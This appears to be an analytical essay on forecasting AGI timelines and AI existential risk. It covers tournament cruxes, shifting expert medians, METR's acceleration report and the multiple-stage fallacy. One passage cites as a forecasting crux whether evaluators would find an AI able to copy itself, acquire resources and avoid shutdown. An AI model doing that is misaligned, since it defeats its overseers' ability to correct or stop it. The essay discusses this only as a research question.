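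In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, sceptics and concerned participants debated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments may not have caused the fall. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why the two sides still disagreed, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier tournament, in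 which neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

The 22 participants also looked for cruxes, mostly questions that would resolve by 2030, and the study scored each one in two ways. A question's value of information is how much the answer would change one person's forecast, averaged over the possible answers. Its value of discrimination is how much the answer would change the gap between two people's forecasts. For scale, the study compared each question's value of information with that of an oracle that reveals whether AI causes the catastrophe.

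At least half of the participants in each camp had a question worth 5–10% of the oracle. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical question for each camp. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their figures.

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast today | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast after a yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
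| Forecast after a no | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Share of uncertainty removed, using entropy | 5% | 9% |
| Share of uncertainty removed, using variance | 5% | 1.4% |

Entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), is another measure of uncertainty. The study appears to have used it, since entropy reproduces the 5–10% figure for both people. The choice between entropy and variance hardly matters at 25%, but at 1% the same news scores much higher under entropy. The sceptic's forecast more than triples after a yes, but only to 3.4%. A question can therefore have 9% of an oracle's value and still leave a sceptic almost as far from the other camp as before.

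One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between sceptics and concerned participants was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown on its own. Sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments for danger but said a real demonstration would move them. Concerned participants said years without one would reassure them. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer would narrow the gap on average from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

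### Why one answer closes so little of a large gap

The institute's explanation is that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would bring them much closer on average, because if they had one they would already disagree less. This follows from the rule that a person's forecast today equals the average of their possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is. If both sides give a question the same chance of a yes, the average gap after the answer must equal today's gap. For example, if yes and no are equally likely and a yes would narrow the gap by ten points, a no must widen it by ten. The answer can narrow the gap on average only if the two sides give a yes different chances.

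One question can settle a dispute completely only if today's gap between the two sides' forecasts equals the difference between their odds on the question multiplied by how far the answer would move the forecast. A 20-point gap would need, for example, one side at 90% and the other at 50%, and an answer that moved the forecast by 50 points. The two camps were unlikely to find such a question. In the earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about the next few years of AI while disagreeing about extinction. In the 2023 study, the two camps were also uncertain about different things. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power.

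Ana and Ben, the invented forecasters who argued about data, did expect different answers. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts from 40 points to an average of 37 by Ana's odds and 29 by Ben's, although the more likely answer would widen it slightly.

Settling several questions together might move forecasters more, but the study can't show how much more because, as the institute acknowledges, it didn't measure how the questions correlate. For example, if AI is found to seek power, it can probably also write and deploy other AI, so the second answer would add little to the first. Answers can also reinforce each other, as they do in the ten-condition forecast for 2043. Adding up the 1.2-point gains from separate questions therefore can't predict where the two camps will stand in 2030.

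### A ninefold gain on a small number

The institute also tried to find better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would shift their estimate of AI causing human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions with clear resolution rules, and eight skilled forecasters estimated how the answer to each would change their own estimate. The researchers then compared 13 of the new questions with ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. Among those that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

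| Question | Origin | Share of an oracle's value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from assets, voting, movement, housing, jobs or the internet by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| A long-running bet on whether AI will pass the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |
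| Machines reach parity with human intelligence | Platforms | 0.14% |
| Restrictions on compute | Platforms | 0.13% |

The platform questions were worth so little that a ninefold improvement still leaves most of the new ones at a few percent or less. The best question in the table is about a disaster that would be a large step towards the outcome. The sample was small, and the eight raters were relatively sceptical and made many of their judgements quickly. The interviewed experts gave more weight to alignment than the raters did.

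These results don't carry over directly to timelines, because both studies asked about catastrophe by 2100. In the 2023 study, the two camps nearly agreed that powerful AI would exist by then. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance of AI that exceeds people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. But the published cruxes are rated by how much they would change the forecast chance of catastrophe, so they don't show which answer would bring those two dates closer.

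### Two medians that moved together

Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project have repeatedly published medians for the Automated Coder.

| Forecasts as of | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A little over two years |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | About two years |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | 26 months |

Both medians moved about two years closer in eight months, and the gap between them hardly changed.

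Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four reasons for the April change. METR had issued a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and results had come in for three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasters had shortened their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. These reasons overlap, because the new measurements and models led the forecasters to shorten the doubling time. Nearly all of the change came from one question, how fast AI was getting better at coding.

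Opus 4.6 was impressive enough to persuade Kokotajlo that AI had less far to go, so he cut the required time horizon from three years to one, although no constraint had been removed. The cut eliminates about 1.6 doublings. At four months each, that saves a little over six months, roughly a third of his forecast's move from late 2029 to mid 2028. It saves less if each doubling takes less time than the last.

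In August the forecasters added methods based on coding uplift and revenue, which gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues also compared events with *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, and found that reality was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo moved the median only one month earlier in response, because the other methods had already given a similar date. Part of the change since April may come from a new definition. The August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which is equivalent to removing a condition from a conjunctive forecast. Previously, the forecasters had not settled whether to allow for government action.

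The gap persisted because the news was about the speed of coding progress, and much of the disagreement is about something else. Lifland moves the model's date later to allow for unnoticed mistakes and limitations. Lifland also forecast a later date than the group's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger coding milestone. Lifland's median was 2030, which Lifland now thinks looks more accurate. In August, Lifland and colleagues put Kokotajlo's 10th percentile at January 2027 and Lifland's at June 2027, but the 90th percentiles at April 2030 and October 2070, respectively. Better coding results are weak evidence about unknown obstacles, which probably account for much of Lifland's long tail.

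### One report in November

A single finding moved the forecasts much further in November 2026, when METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues converted into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone. Their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by that date, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. Lifland and colleagues all now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, had been January 2030. Other evidence contributed to the change, but they name the METR report as the biggest single source.

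The size of the move fits the rule for confirming a condition, since learning something a forecaster thought 4% likely can multiply the forecast by up to 25. The finding also directly concerned AI's contribution to its own development, the part of the model that matters most for an early date.

How far the date should move depends on how the forecaster uses the finding. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress, with no further help from automation, gave July or September 2027. An extrapolation of what staff reported about their own productivity gave mid-2028. The finding is also uncertain. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, and AI accounts for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is only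 about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues also tested 1.2 as a possible speed-up for May 2026. If both figures were right, the speed-up would not have grown between May and November.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report gives many people with long timelines no reason to change their forecasts. They usually expect the delay to come after AI has automated AI research, for example because AI companies will struggle to collect data in other fields. METR studied only the automation of AI research, which these people never expected to be the last constraint. Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but then became less comfortable with that position, partly because growth in compute for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration.

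### Erdil's 2040

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is one of the best-known forecasters with long timelines. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040 and records a conversation with Kokotajlo about why their dates differ. According to the *Five Hinge‑Questions* post, Erdil argued in 2025 that algorithmic advances need a lot of compute for experiments. In November 2026 Erdil still saw this as the main disagreement. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance to a software intelligence explosion within three years, on the scale of ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence, but doesn't claim to know that chips will prevent such an explosion. Anthropic's acceleration doesn't settle the matter, because the company's compute was still growing.

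A difference of about 30 points in that one probability can put two forecasters' medians more than a decade apart. Someone who gives just over 50% to an explosion before 2029 has a median before 2029, but someone who gives it 20% can have a median of 2040 or later. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference in probability was not huge, and that the world needs a serious plan in either case.

Learning whether an explosion is coming by the end of 2029 would move Erdil's forecast much further if the answer were yes than if it were no. Suppose Erdil gives the explosion a 15% chance and gives almost no chance to full automation by any other means before then. A yes would raise the forecast for 2029 from about 15% to nearly 100%. A no would remove the earliest 15% of the distribution, and the new median would fall where the old forecast had reached 57.5%. If the old forecast places 3% on each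 year around 2040, the median moves two and a half years later. This crux can move the forecast so far because it is nearly the same question as the forecast. A definite answer may not come much before the explosion itself.

A single median can't show how far Erdil has moved since 2025, but Erdil's predictions for 2027 suggest that rapid progress alone would not make the median much earlier. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, an online video game shop, and control robots doing simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. The 2040 median already includes that progress.

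### Patel and on-the-job learning

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI models lack basic learning abilities that people have, and that this limits their usefulness at work. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that Patel's interviews were central to the industry's gloomy mood in October 2025. His guests argued that AI could not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, learned continually, or improved in some other major way. Two months later, programmers found that Claude Opus 4.5 could finish substantial projects alone.

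As far as Wiblin could tell, developers had made no progress on the supposed blockers. For well-specified programming work, companies had bypassed them by adding data, compute and reinforcement learning until models made few enough mistakes at each step to get through long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a hundred-step task without an error 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time.

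It remained for other kinds of work. When Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put an AI system in charge of a café in Stockholm, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin counts the fact that the café operated at all as a partial success, since most new cafés fail under human managers too. In a simulated vending-machine business, recent models made about $10,000, while the test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000.

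In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in the autumn, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel thought it would take at least the better part of a decade. The evidence behind the change included the METR report and Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. It also included spending at OpenAI, where the top tenth of researchers by usage went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. Patel gives particular weight to mathematics, where AI went from unreliable four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.

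All of this evidence bears on one question, whether AI can do AI research. Patel grants that AI has so far proved theorems without showing that it can ask deep new questions. That is a serious limit in mathematics, where the aim is to understand. AI companies care much more about whether a change measurably improves a model, so persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields may be enough for their research.

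Patel has not changed position on learning. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still argues that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do a video editor's job. The new date depends on automated researchers finding the missing abilities, and Patel expects them to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. The forecast therefore changed because Patel revised an estimate of how quickly researchers could remove the constraint, not because there was any sign that they had begun to.

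Cindy Wu objected that researchers must first turn a vague goal into a measure that AI can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel replied that good measures exist, including pretraining loss, the speed at which an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and whether an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel added that learning methods tend to spread to other tasks, as the transformer did after researchers invented it for translation. The reply is strongest for pretraining, where developers already optimise the measure directly. It is weaker for learning a job, because the results of messy work can take weeks or months to appear.

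Patel and the AI Futures Project reached their new dates within three days of each other, but both relied on METR's report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A similar dependence had already appeared in the 2023 study, where one of the most informative questions for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

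## Linked conditions and missing routes

Patel's date moved because automated research began to look like a way around a constraint. METR's November report moved several dates at once because it concerned AI's contribution to its own development, on which much else depends. A conjunctive forecast can miss both effects, which makes its probability too low and its response to good news too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, calls this error the "multiple-stage fallacy" and has illustrated it with an election forecast.

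### Six stages at 50%

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplying 50% six times gives about 1.6%.

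By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. Trump's win doesn't prove that the 2% estimate was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky grants that a low estimate might have been reasonable in 2015. The 25% is harder to defend, because a candidate who has survived four even-odds contests is probably stronger than the one Silver pictured in August, so the estimates for the last two stages should have been higher.

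Silver had already stopped using this arithmetic by then. Morris (2016) puts Silver's estimate in early January at 12% or 13%. Iowa had not voted, so Trump had passed at most two of the six stages, and a 50% chance at each remaining stage would have given him 6% at most. In a post-mortem quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), Silver judged that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Raising the estimate for every stage from 50% to 70% would have given 12%. Raising only the combined probability of passing the last two stages, from 25% to 75%, would have given 4.7%.

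The list of stages may not be the main cause of Silver's error. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, argued that the data had long pointed towards Trump and that Silver had gone beyond them without building a real statistical model. Both explanations can be true, because if Silver started from an impression that Trump was a weak candidate, a list of six stages let him count that impression six times.

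Two of the three errors Yudkowsky describes are estimating a later step without assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, as Silver probably did, and treating a step as necessary when the outcome can happen without it. The endgame was unnecessary in this sense because, according to Arbital, Trump won enough delegates before the convention that there was none. Including such a step barely lowers the forecast if the forecaster defines it as "Trump does not lose at the convention" and assumes that he arrives with a majority, because its probability is then close to 100%, but giving it 50% halves the forecast.

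The remaining error is a reluctance to use probabilities near one. The market price in March implied about a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. Yudkowsky says these numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market behind them, especially to people who have read that events rated 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time.

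The effect grows as the list gets longer, and underestimating each step makes a forecaster overconfident that the outcome won't happen. If a condition has an 80% chance and a forecaster splits it into four equally likely steps, each step should get about 95%. A forecaster who never goes above 90% will give the same condition at most 66%, only because the description is more detailed.

### One fact behind ten conditions

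Suppose a milestone needs ten conditions, each with a 60% chance. If they are independent, the forecast is 0.6^10, or 0.6%, and learning that one condition holds raises it to 1.0%.

Now suppose that all ten depend on how fast AI progresses in general. Fast progress has a 50% chance. Each condition has a 95% chance if progress is fast and a 25% chance if it is not. Someone who considers the conditions one at a time will still put each at 60%, the average of 95% and 25%. But the probability that all ten hold is

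0.5 × 0.95^10 + 0.5 × 0.25^10 = 0.30

or about fifty times the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, because ten conditions at 25% almost never hold together.

One favourable answer now lifts the forecast from 30% to 50%, mostly because it is evidence of fast progress. It raises the probability of fast progress from 50% to 79%, which makes the other nine conditions more likely. Removing a condition from the list adds little, since that condition was already 95% likely if progress was fast.

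| Favourable answers so far | Forecast if conditions are independent | Forecast if fast progress links them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 30% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 62% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 69% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 77% |

Learning one answer removes 0.4% of the variance if the conditions are independent and 28% if they are linked. Learning directly whether progress is fast would remove 43% and move the forecast to either 60% or almost zero.

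The joint forecast depends heavily on how strong the link is. If each condition had a 70% chance with fast progress and 50% without it, the average would still be 60%, but the joint forecast would be only 1.5%, and one favourable answer would raise it to 2.4%. A critic who objects to a low forecast because its conditions are correlated therefore has to argue that the correlation is strong.

A forecaster who multiplies properly conditional probabilities will get the right answer in the linked case. The first condition gets 60%, the second 80%, the third 90%, the fourth 94%, and the remaining six about 95% each, for a product of 30%. People hesitate to write down numbers this high. If a forecaster understands the need to condition but raises each estimate only half as far as necessary, to 70% for the second condition, 75% for the third and about 77% for each of the others, the product is 5%.

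Yudkowsky suspects that people usually fall short in this way, because imagining that four unlikely things have happened changes their beliefs much less than seeing them happen. In part, they fail to imagine that they were wrong about the subject in general. A sceptic might give each of ten independent conditions 60%, while an optimist gives each 95%. If the sceptic allows a 10% chance that the optimist understands the subject better, the sceptic's forecast that all ten conditions will hold should be 6.5%, not 0.6%. If three of the conditions turn out to hold, the sceptic should raise the chance that the optimist is right to 31% and the forecast to 23%. Without that allowance, the forecast would rise only to 2.8%.

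### A second way through

An alternative route raises the estimate for a single step. Suppose AGI needs a way for models to learn on the job, and one line of research has a 30% chance of providing it by the deadline. If a second, independent line has the same chance, the step fails only if both do, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The step then has a 51% chance of success, and the whole forecast rises by a factor of 1.7, whatever the other conditions are. If a forecast overlooks a second route like this for each of three steps, it should be almost five times as high.

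A forecaster who leaves out the second route will also react wrongly to news. They will cut the forecast to zero on learning that the first line of research has failed, when they should cut it by about 40%. They will leave it unchanged on learning that the second line has succeeded, when it should nearly double.

When two routes share a cause of failure, as they often do, the second adds less. Suppose that each route has a 55% chance of working if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is not, with both speeds equally likely. Each route then has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 45%, compared with 51% if the routes were independent. For the same individual probabilities, a common cause raises the chance that several conditions all hold and lowers the chance that at least one of several routes works.

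### Whether multiplying is a fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of stages is valid whether or not the stages are independent, because the chain rule makes each probability conditional on the earlier stages. Some readers wrongly take the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to mean that the multiplication is a mistake. Conditioning on earlier successes can lower a later estimate as well as raise it. If developers noticed and fixed three problems only after each had occurred, their record is a reason to doubt that they will prevent the fourth in advance.

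Commenters on Yudkowsky's post complained that the label blurs a method with its misuse. A critic can count the stages and announce the fallacy without identifying a wrong number. Yudkowsky lists the errors and also recommends never using the method. The post's most severe example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in order to revive them later, would work. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

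In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that the estimates did assume the earlier steps had gone well, as a footnote explained. Kaufman also saw no serious alternative route to include, since the main rival to scanning a frozen brain was reviving the body directly, which Kaufman put below 0.1%. Kaufman denied looking for reasons to doubt, having set a threshold in advance and planned to sign up if the result exceeded it. Kaufman did admit that the first version had so many categories of "other" that unlisted problems alone had a 75% chance of causing failure, and a later version corrected this.

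A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out a remaining weakness in Kaufman's cryonics estimate. The estimate implied only about a 3% chance that the early stages, getting a person frozen and keeping them frozen, would go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and that would also lower most of the later risks. Kaufman agreed that such a world is hard to imagine and that forecasts made this way therefore deserve less trust.

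Kaufman still recommends the method. Listing steps makes forecasters think about what could go wrong, which counters the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take by picturing it going smoothly. Online businesses also routinely use the method to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy. If 10% click, 20% of those register and 5% of those pay, multiplying the rates correctly gives one buyer per thousand viewers.

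That example supports AI forecasts less than it seems to. A business can measure each rate on thousands of customers, and it measures the later rates only among people who passed the earlier steps, so those rates are already conditional. Nobody can measure how often chip production expands after somebody invents AGI. The evidence from forecasting is also limited on both sides. Yudkowsky had two examples of failure. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that ran forecasting tournaments, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. Kaufman asked for more cases before anyone called it a fallacy.

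Listing many routes to an outcome can produce the opposite error. Ten independent routes with a 30% chance each give a 97% chance that at least one works, but if they share a cause as in the previous example, the chance is 70%. People also avoid probabilities near zero because they feel like dismissals. If a forecaster rounds ten independent routes up from 3% to 10% each, the chance that at least one works rises from 26% to 65%. People who argue that AGI will come soon because there are many ways to reach it seldom write out this calculation, so the inflation is harder to notice than a low product in a table.

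### The argument over the ten conditions for 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions for transformative AGI by 2043 to get 0.4%, had considered both objections. They believed they had not missed parallel routes, because they had described the steps without assuming particular algorithms. They also said they had used conditional probabilities, and that doing so had pushed their estimates both up and down. They expected a world on its way to transformative AGI to build factories much faster, but also to face higher risks of war, restrictive regulation and engineered pandemics. Readers who discussed the paper online in 2023 disputed much of this, and Sanders replied to many of them.

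One dispute concerned the estimated 40% chance that somebody would find a way for AGI to learn faster than people. The worry is that an AI may have to practise in the real world for years, one attempt after another. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that developers can run tens of thousands of copies at once, and that 10,000 copies would very probably cut the elapsed time tenfold, which would be enough. People also learn most physical skills within ten years, and the forecast allowed twenty.

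Sanders answered that extra copies help only if a simulation is accurate or real feedback is cheap. Driverless cars had neither advantage and were learning more slowly than teenagers, despite billions of dollars of investment. The difficulty also depends on when AGI arrives, since an AGI that arrived in 2038 would have only about four years to learn nearly every job. Sanders was open to raising the estimate but not to removing the condition.

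Christiano then asked how the slow progress of driverless cars could support several conditions at once. A lack of good enough algorithms would explain the delay by itself, so the delay is weak evidence that learning from real feedback would be slow even with good algorithms. If a forecaster lowers both estimates because of the same disappointing record, their pessimism is a common cause of both low estimates. Christiano had also attributed to the paper the view that cars lack enough computing power to learn to drive, but dropped this when Sanders denied claiming it.

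Christiano's broader objection was that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. If five independent quantities have symmetric, bell-shaped distributions, their sum has a 50% chance of being above its average, but the chance that all five are above theirs is 1 in 32, or about 3%. When only the sum has to be above average, multiplying the five probabilities gives an answer sixteen times too low. Better conditioning doesn't fix this, because the mistake is requiring all five quantities to be above average.

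AI has several such trade-offs. Better algorithms reduce the computation each task needs, which lowers running costs and the number of chips industry must build. A more capable AI can do useful work with a clumsier robot. Christiano later withdrew part of the objection, because the estimate for running costs does allow for AI that needs far less computation than a brain. Sanders added that the paper averages over a wide range of possible requirements. But that defence covers only running costs. The separate conditions for robots and chip production still multiply the forecast by 60% and 46%, and one commenter thought industry would have enough chips by 2043 without any massive expansion.

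Sanders conceded more on war. The 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war depends heavily on the risk that China will invade Taiwan, where TSMC makes many of the most advanced chips. But the estimate is conditional on industry having already expanded chip production massively, and a commenter argued that Taiwan would then matter much less. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate may have relied too much on where factories are today. Raising the estimate from 70% to 85% increases the forecast only from 0.40% to 0.49%.

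Another objection was that the list includes five kinds of event that could delay AI but none that could speed it up. For example, a war over Taiwan might lead governments to spend far more on AI. When Sanders asked how likely it was that an invasion would raise the chance of transformative AGI by 2043, one commenter guessed 20%.

Another commenter worked out what happens if the forecast includes "rerailments", events that put a world back on track. The commenter suggested an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs from an AGI too expensive for wide use, and an economic boom that floods the field with money. On the paper's numbers, the five technical and industrial conditions hold about 1% of the time, and a world on track avoids all five setbacks 38% of the time. If each of the three helpful events has a 5% chance of rescuing a world that is off track, at least one does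 so 14% of the time. The forecast is then

0.99 × 14% + 0.01 × 38% = 14%

compared with 0.4% before. With a 1% chance for each event, it is about 3%. Sanders agreed that the paper had not given these scenarios any explicit probability, that doing so leads to much higher numbers, and that it was very reasonable to do so.

The 5% figures are invented, though, and the commenter gave a reason they may be too high. If only 1% of worlds are on track, most of those are probably only just on track, so a short delay would push them past 2043. Most of the others miss the deadline by decades, and an arms race might not make up that much time. But if the forecast for the technical steps is too low, more worlds miss the deadline narrowly, and helpful events matter more.

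The largest disagreement was about AI speeding up its own development. Christiano thought that automating research and development would radically shorten timelines to AGI. Sanders expected a modest effect until AI was close to transformative. If AI did half the work at a company with 400 employees, they could do the work of 800, which would help but would not transform the field. Like other sceptics, Sanders expected a shortage of chips for experiments to limit progress even if labour were free. Sanders also argued that forecasters can assume help only from AGI's less capable predecessors in building the factories needed to train the first AGI.

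Sanders suggested to Christiano that the speed of AI self-improvement was the main source of their disagreement, and that if it was high, the paper's conditional probabilities would look "too low and too independent". Christiano agreed. None of the ten conditions covers this speed, but it affects at least the first five, so the table of single answers understates how far one discovery could move the forecast.

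As a rough illustration, if rapid self-improvement raised the probability of each of the first five conditions to 90% and left the chances of derailment unchanged, the forecast would be 22%. Someone who gives rapid self-improvement a 20% chance, and keeps the 0.4% forecast for all other cases, should start with an overall forecast of 4.8%. Learning that self-improvement is rapid would then raise their forecast by 17 percentage points. The most that settling any single condition on the original list can raise the published forecast is 2.1 points, from learning that running costs will fall far enough.

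METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is evidence on this question that neither side had in 2023. It should raise the estimate for algorithms more than those for robots and chip factories, which also depend on how quickly companies can build things.

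## Telling a justified structure from one that protects a conclusion

A sceptic could accept METR's estimate, treat the algorithms condition as settled, and still put AGI by 2043 below 1%. Multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions can produce that number, but so can refusing to change one's mind. Telling these apart requires looking at the forecaster's published reasons and how the forecaster treated each one as news came in.

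### Well-supported numbers and protected ones

Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance that a coin lands heads at 50%. Ana has watched it land heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. Ben has never seen it tossed and thinks every degree of bias equally likely. If the next ten tosses all come up heads, Ana should move to about 50.5% and Ben to about 92%. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called the stability of a credence (a degree of belief) like Ana's "resilience", and another philosopher, James Joyce, connected resilience with the weight of the evidence behind the credence.

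A forecast of 0.4% can be as steady as Ana's 50% with much less evidence behind it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote "hard to say" beside their estimates for algorithms and for fast learning, and said they were very uncertain about how much computation AGI would need. Those estimates resemble Ben's, so good evidence should move them a long way. The product would still move by only a few points, because the remaining conditions keep it low. A steady total is therefore little indication that the estimates are well supported, and readers should check how far each one has moved.

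The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos described a different source of stability in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968). He argued that scientists treat some ideas as a "hard core" they won't give up, and surround it with a "protective belt" of other assumptions, which they change when an observation conflicts with a prediction. In an invented example, a planet strays from the path Newton's theory predicts. A Newtonian blames the pull of a small unseen planet and plans a bigger telescope to find it. When the telescope finds nothing, the Newtonian proposes that a dust cloud is hiding the planet and sends up a satellite. When the satellite finds no cloud, the Newtonian blames the instruments.

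Lakatos didn't think this irrational. With each repair, the Newtonian committed to a new claim that astronomers could check. Lakatos called a series of repairs progressive if each one adds testable claims and at least some of those claims come true, and degenerating if the repairs only redescribe the failure. It can take a long time to tell which kind a series is. In 1815 the chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, yet chlorine kept coming out at 35.5, and by 1860 one leading chemist had declared the idea baseless. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples. They were more or less right, but nobody could show it until after 1910, when Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy worked out that one element can contain atoms of different weights that chemical methods can't separate.

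In a timeline forecast, the hard core might be "AGI is decades away" or "AGI is a few years away", and the belt is the list of conditions still to meet or routes still to try.

### Checking a list of conditions

A condition is much more useful if the forecaster wrote it down early and named an observation that would settle it. Wiblin did this in July 2026 for the gap between clean tasks, such as programming, and messy ones, such as running a business. If the shop and café that Andon Labs handed over to AI began to make money in competition with human managers, Wiblin would take it as a sign that AI was close to doing whole jobs. The algorithms condition for 2043 has no such test. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that something fundamental was missing but weren't sure what it was, or whether it was a single thing, so this condition could stay open through almost any amount of progress.

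Each condition should also be necessary, and the forecaster should say which one is the bottleneck. Continual learning seemed to be required for significant jobs until programmers began delegating whole projects to models without it. A sceptic who had relied on that requirement then had to either treat programming as an exception or drop the requirement. A forecaster can say "many things could still go wrong" at any time with little risk of being proved wrong. Wiblin made a prediction that could more easily be proved wrong, that chip supply would slow AI progress around 2030, when the industry will already be using a large fraction of the chips and memory that factories produce.

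If the three technical steps for 2043 all succeeded, a forecaster who started at 0.4% should move to about 10%. One who moves only to 1% has cut the combined probability of the other seven conditions by a factor of ten. If that cut is spread evenly, the probability of robots falls from 60% to 43%, chips and power from 46% to 33%, avoiding war from 70% to 50%, and avoiding a depression from 95% to 68%. The forecaster should give a reason for each change, because none looks outrageous alone and a reader could easily miss the tenfold total.

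Lost time can be a good reason. The next table assumes that neither robots nor mass chip production has arrived yet, that each has a constant yearly chance of arriving, set to match the 2023 estimates, and that the risk of derailment is also constant.

| Three technical steps succeed at the start of | Robots and chips arrive by 2043 | No derailment in the time left | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 28% | 38% | 10% |
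| 2033 | 9.7% | 61% | 6.0% |
| 2040 | 1.1% | 86% | 1.0% |

1% would be about right in 2040 and hard to defend in 2033. Even the 6% may be too low, because AGI that was cheap to run would probably speed up work on robots and chip factories.

### How much movement to expect in total

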